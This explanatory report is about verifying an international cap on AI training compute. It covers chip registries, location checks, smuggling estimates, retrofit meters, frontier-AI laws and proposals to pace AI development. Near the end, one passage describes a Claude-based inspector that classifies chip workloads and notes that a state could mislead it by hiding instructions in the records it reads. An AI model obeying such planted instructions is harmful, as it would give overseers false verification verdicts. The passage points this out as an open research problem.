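Tracking a chip from the day it is made is easier than finding it later. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each new AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored hall. States would normally refuse to transfer chips outside the system, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. If all this worked, the hidden stock could not grow, and B would need to search only for chips made before the agreement.

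Few factories can make these chips, so the plan looks feasible for now. A secret factory for the most advanced chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. As the threshold falls, less advanced chips become useful for a violation, and secret factories become more realistic. They would still be easier to find than the small data centres they supplied.

A *chip registry* records each chip's identity, owner and location until the chip is destroyed. Ansari compares this to how inspectors account for nuclear material. Most existing chips should be easy to register, because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But all five are American, so a foreign verifier would have to check the entries itself.

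Registered chips can still move. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after t seconds is at most this far away:

d = c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals are slower in optical fibre and the chip needs time to sign. A can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but it can't make a distant chip seem close. Timing answers to several servers in different places narrows down the location.

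Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could check chips' locations this way for less than $1 million over several years, and that H100s already have suitable security hardware. The method could show that a chip was still in the right region, but probably not that it was in the right hall. Someone who had extracted a chip's secret key could also answer in its place from a computer near the server. If a chip stops answering, B learns that it is missing but not where it is.

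### Chips already sold, smuggled or made in China

A firmware update could add a meter to some chips already in use, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install a voluntary update.

Chips sold before a registry opens will remain a problem until they wear out, even as their share of the world's compute shrinks. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the older chips would make up about a sixth of the world's compute two years after the registry opened. But a cap is a fixed number of operations, so 10,000 old H100s can reach it just as quickly no matter how many newer chips there are.

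Smuggling under US export controls gives some idea of how many chips can escape a tracking system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up public allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. In the first method, the share of smuggling that is detected could be from 10% to 80%.

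Evidence from late 2026 points to a larger number, with Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reporting in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At one kilowatt per H100, that would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and more if many are newer models. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data, and the public evidence is mostly a mismatch in trade statistics. Some of that mismatch doesn't indicate smuggling, because Taiwan records where it ships a server while China records where the server was made. The figures also include ordinary servers. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

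The exact total matters less for a compute cap than for export controls, because 1.5% of Epoch's central estimate would be enough to equip a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how hard it can be even to count chips. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In late 2025, Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of them, and two of the eight data-centre operators they were supposed to have visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes the case and estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

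Rented chips need a different rule, because they may be in a third country and belong to a company there. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. A treaty would similarly have to cover the chips A uses abroad, so its registry would need to record each chip's users as well as its owner.

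China's own chips are a small part of world production. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. This low output is a severe handicap in a race with the United States, but about 1% of it would be enough to equip a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. B would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

Inspectors couldn't rely on counting high-bandwidth memory alone, even though its scarcity is the main limit on Huawei's production, because 750,000 chips, half of Epoch's estimate, probably use a slower, more common type of memory. Counting the processor chips would be safer.

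### When less compute is enough

A fixed cap protects less each year as algorithms improve. Ansari cites an argument that efficient open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP "structurally obsolete" as a definition of systemic risk. But compute still matters, since developers would hardly keep buying so many chips if large runs brought no advantage, and better algorithms help the largest runs too. A cap can therefore still limit how far a state gets ahead, even when it no longer keeps everyone below a given capability.

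To keep holding back the same capability, the cap would have to fall:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

C₀ is the original cap, t is the time in years, and g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that g is 3 and the cap starts at 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Years since the agreement | Cap with the same effect | H100s that could reach it in a year, at 40% utilisation |
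|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 |

The original cap is already near the limit of what satellites can support. After two years, B would have to find sites no more conspicuous than a hotel, and after four years, a single container. Even if g were only 2, the last row would show about 500 chips, still far too few for satellites to find.

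### Training across distant sites

A state can spread its hidden chips across several sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step, which requires very fast links. Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds. In one run, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

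These models are small. Training one with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap. It is unclear whether the methods can scale to the largest models. If they can, ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, plus any delay from the slower links. But B would have more chances to notice something. If it had a 5% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, it would have a 40% chance of finding at least one.

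Distance matters less for chips with meters, because Petrie and Aarne's log tracks data between chips however far apart they are. If a run were split between two metered halls, the log would still show its total compute. Rules based on the size or speed of a cluster are more vulnerable. Ansari describes a possible limit of less than one gigabyte per second on links between approved groups of chips, but sending a full copy of a 405-billion-parameter model every 38 minutes takes only about a third of that. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include such limits in their own proposal, call their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable".

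### Capability that comes from elsewhere

A student model can gain capability through distillation from a parent model that was trained without metering, either at a hidden site or in a country outside the agreement. Open-weight models pose the same problem, because nobody can recall them after release and users can remove or forge records of their origin.

A model can also become more capable without further training, by reasoning at greater length before it answers or by producing many answers and picking the best. Meters would record this computation, but a cap on training would not restrict it. Ansari finds no comprehensive proposal for governing the compute used to run models. Counting FLOP may even understate how fast this compute is growing. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The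 first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to identify, because a meter can't distinguish the model's practice attempts from ordinary use. If an agreement exempted customer work from the cap, A could describe these attempts as customer work, and to check this, B would need to know what happened to the outputs.

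### Lower caps, fewer chips or different rules

The two states could start with a low cap or agree on a schedule for lowering it. A schedule would avoid a new negotiation each time algorithms improved, but the states would have to guess the rate of improvement in advance. Lower caps also affect more harmless work. Ansari cites a warning that tightening limits enough to stop dangerous small models would disrupt many academic and business uses. As the cap fell, enforcement would depend more on the registry and on factory inspections, because satellites can't find the small sites that could exceed it.

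Alternatively, an agreement could limit how many chips each state has. Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al. both include caps on chip production. A limit on total capacity would restrict both training and use, so B wouldn't have to distinguish between them. But it couldn't replace a training cap. A state with a million H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three days at 40% utilisation. For that to take a year, the state could have only about 7,900 H100s, far too few for a modern AI industry.

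The two states would also have to agree on a ratio of compute between them. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the United States has seven times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027 if it takes a transactional approach to China, and twelve times as much if it enforces strict controls. China would be unlikely to accept a freeze at either ratio. Waiting might narrow the gap, but it would also give Chinese factories time to make more of the chips that B would have to track.

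Rules on what developers train would address dangerous capabilities directly. B could require tests of every model that came out of a declared hall, including small models and models distilled from larger ones. The agreement could also ban certain kinds of research to slow improvements in algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying how much time such bans would gain, since nobody has measured it. The bans would be hard to verify, because a new algorithm may need only a few pages of code and some small experiments. Tests are easier to check, but only for the models A submits. Testers would never see a model trained at a hidden site unless A released it or someone revealed that it existed.

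## Introducing the system in stages

States A and B could start verifying a cap before the complete system exists, using bills, power readings and inspections, which are available now. Once engineers have tested separate devices, they could add them to existing data centres, and chipmakers could build meters into later generations of chips. Companies could also begin producing signed compute reports under domestic laws and contracts, without waiting for a treaty.

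### How ready each part is

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. These are the ones that matter most for a compute cap:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | production systems or working prototypes exist | cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection, workload classifiers where operators cooperate |
| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers, commercial attestation |
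| Requires R&D | plausible, but no working prototype | FLOP meters on chips, guarantee processors, proof of training, off-switches, attestation that can withstand a state |
| Speculative | a concept only | joint cryptographic control of training runs |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, not the result of an expert survey. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along than the ratings suggest.

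Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. Billing records, for example, are ready, but Ansari rates them a poor fit for treaty verification. Inspections and power monitoring are exceptions, since they are ready and suit a treaty well.

Parts of this assessment are already out of date, including Ansari's statements that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion and that confidential computing was limited to single chips. But attestation is still not strong enough for a treaty, because researchers keep breaking the security of the processors it depends on.

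### What could be running within months

B could start by counting the chips in A's hall, recording their identities and putting meters on the power supply. B could also send challenges to chips that support attestation, though their reports wouldn't yet include a count of operations.

A firmware update could add that count. Petrie and Aarne consider firmware and software changes the fastest to deploy, but they rely on whatever security the chip already has. Auditors may also find new firmware on a proprietary chip harder to check than a separate, open device. A firmware meter would therefore suit domestic regulation first, and, under a treaty, B could treat its readings only as declarations.

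### Adding devices to existing data centres

New chips take years to arrive, so Cankaya wants a system of taps and auditing rooms that takes only weeks or months to add to existing data centres and uses parts that manufacturers can already supply in quantity. The system should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A's 20,000 H100s are worth $600 million at $30,000 each, so the system for the hall would have to cost less than $60 million, and ideally less than $6 million ($300 per chip).

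These figures are design requirements, not estimates of the system's cost. Some parts have a good chance of meeting them. Deutsche Börse, for instance, has used 60 commercial devices to copy, timestamp and record the traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network. Other parts are further from meeting them. The best filters for stopping signals from leaking through power lines are low-volume products that workers assemble and test mostly by hand. A and B would also have to pay guards and inspectors for as long as the agreement lasted.

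Petrie and Aarne describe another possible retrofit. Each tray in Nvidia's 72-chip racks has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. A guarantee processor in one of these slots could read the AI chips' memory directly. But a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify the data, because it passes through other components on the way. Nvidia's confidential mode also currently blocks this access, so the company might have to change that mode.

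Retrofits matter most for countries that can't buy the newest chips. If China's data centres were full of older or domestic accelerators, a meter available only in Nvidia's next generation of chips would do little to verify China's compliance.

### How long new chips would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate the time needed for a meter built into the chip by adding two periods:

- 1 to 4 years to get the changes into all the leading chip designs
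- 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development

The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers start work. The first period is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, though some sources say a major change takes about three years. The second period comes from Epoch AI's data on how quickly new Nvidia generations have displaced old ones, and it would be longer if the growth in computing power slowed.

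If manufacturers started in January 2027, metered chips would take over frontier development between about September 2030 and late 2034. A state could still use the older chips to break a fixed cap.

Ansari cites a slightly slower estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment. Work that began in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari compares this with the period in which governments can insist on changes to advanced chip designs because so few companies make the chips. That period might end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are illustrative, but they are a reason for governments to fund the engineering before agreeing on a cap.

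In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030, but by December 2026 there was only a partial prototype. Built-in meters could not have met the 2027 target, because even the fastest estimate for them, counted from April 2025, runs to the end of 2028. Only a retrofit or a firmware update could have been ready in time, and many of the data centres Petrie and Aarne hoped to equip are now being built without either.

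### What existing laws require of companies

Domestic law can bind companies much sooner. The four main laws on frontier AI have similar aims but differ in how much outside checking they require. The table draws on the EU's AI Act, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers | Yearly independent audit |
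|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, document training compute | no |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | no |
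| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | similar to California's and New York's | from 2028 |

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million in computing time. A $1 million fine is less than 1% of that, so the American penalties would do little to deter a company that wants to hide a large run.

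Ansari points out that neither the EU, the United States nor the UK has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. Attested reports could help in several places:

**Audits.** An auditor in Illinois could ask for signed readings from all of a developer's chips and compare the total with the training runs the developer had declared. This would help show whether the developer had left out a run, and the auditor wouldn't need to see any model weights. Ansari cites a four-level scale of AI auditing whose highest level combines hardware attestation with short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample chips. The scale's inventors say the highest levels are not yet feasible, so early audits would have to accept weaker evidence.

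**Regulatory filings.** The EU already requires developers to document their training compute. The European Commission could accept a meter's signed count as better evidence than an estimate with a 30% margin of error, which would give companies a reason to adopt meters voluntarily.

**Licences.** The new US rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million points of processing performance supplied to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). A chip's points are its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in its number format, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A licence could require the data centre to submit signed readings of how much computation those customers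 did.

Ansari warns against making any of this compulsory too early. If a law requires a technology that doesn't exist yet, nobody can enforce it, and the regulator loses credibility. It would be safer to let companies use attested reports where they can, and require them only after the meters have passed independent tests.

### Nvidia's contracts and the Chip Security Act

Chipmakers can impose conditions without a new law. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, around 1% or less of the number Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

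Nvidia has gone further in some of its dealings with these companies. According to Faisal, it reportedly demands lists of their customers before it allocates chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says cloud companies in the region reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Because demand for chips exceeds supply, buyers have little choice but to accept such terms.

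Some companies may accept compute meters willingly. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia who called the new US rules "another hurdle" but said the company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. Compute meters could spread in the same way if metered customers got faster approval.

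Fleet Intelligence is still far from being a treaty meter. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers. Location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and they can't show who is using a chip. The signed reports are available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The arrangement also serves American regulators, so China would have no reason to accept it as neutral evidence.

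The *Chip Security Act* was introduced in Congress in May 2025. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America lists three methods in the draft, none of which measures compute: facility inspections, company attestations, and signals sent by the chips.

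The act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defence policy bill, and that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. The same bill contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

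Together, the two measures could make a future treaty harder to verify. Nvidia's newest chips have the best attestation, but China would be unable to buy them legally. Chinese data centres would then rely more on older, domestic or smuggled chips, all of which are harder to meter.

### Proposals to pace AI development

Support for a slower pace grew during 2026, including inside AI companies. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

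Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

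In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Governments could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

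Signed compute reports would fit well with the proposals for audits and embedded evaluators. An evaluator who could see the readings from every chip would be harder to mislead about an undeclared run. The waiting period is harder to check, because a verifier would need records of what the new model did as well as a FLOP count.

Critics have focused on who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really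 arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei concedes part of the criticism. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him admitting that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A meter would limit that choice for one important fact, the amount of compute used, provided someone outside the company checked the readings and knew how many chips should be sending them.

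### From company reports to a treaty duty

A treaty would bind states, but companies run most of the chips. State A would therefore have to pass much of its duty on to them through domestic law. Nuclear safeguards work in a similar way, with each state keeping national accounts of its nuclear material for international inspectors to check. The equivalent for compute might have four steps:

1. Each company sends signed readings and a list of its large training runs to A's regulator.
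2. The regulator adds up the readings, compares them with bills and power use, and investigates any gaps.
3. A declares the totals to B and hands over hashes of the records behind them.
4. B picks some of the records at random and checks them under the treaty's own procedures.

The regulator would make B's job easier by catching many honest mistakes before they looked like violations. But B couldn't skip the last step. Cankaya assumes that in the worst case a government colludes with all its companies, and a company that falsifies its records on government orders has no reason to fear a domestic fine.

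Laws written for companies also leave gaps that a treaty would have to close. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they wouldn't cover a military laboratory that sells nothing. A's regulator would need legal authority to share company records with a foreign government. A and B would have to write the same counting rules into their domestic laws.

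Ansari suggests that countries start now on common standards for chip registries, customer checks and hardware security. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Countries could align their compute reporting in this way without a formal treaty, and a later treaty could build on reports that companies were already producing.

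### Pilot projects so far

Each pilot has tested a small part of the system. The pilots include the UK AI Security Institute's confidential safety tests and the power-monitoring prototype from the flexHEG project, whose reports the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned.

Work on retrofits is at a similarly early stage. Amodo, the engineering firm behind the memory-wiping trial, is studying whether optical splitters work on the very fast links that taps would have to cover to monitor training. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative has published a design for a tap in which processors check the same hashes without relying on one another, but Cankaya says the design still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it.

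Cankaya also describes an AI inspector built by Hausenloy and Li. It uses Anthropic's Claude model to read measurements such as a chip's power and memory use, then gives a verdict on whether the chip was training a model or running one, along with its confidence and reasons. Such an inspector could reduce the number of people who see a company's records. However, A might be able to mislead it by hiding instructions in the records, and how to resist such attacks is still an open research question.

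A useful next pilot would have a company's chips send signed operation counts to an outside auditor throughout one large training run, while a separate team tried to falsify the counts. Nvidia has already compared chip counters with training software on 6,144 chips, so the main additions would be the signatures, the auditor and the team attempting falsification.
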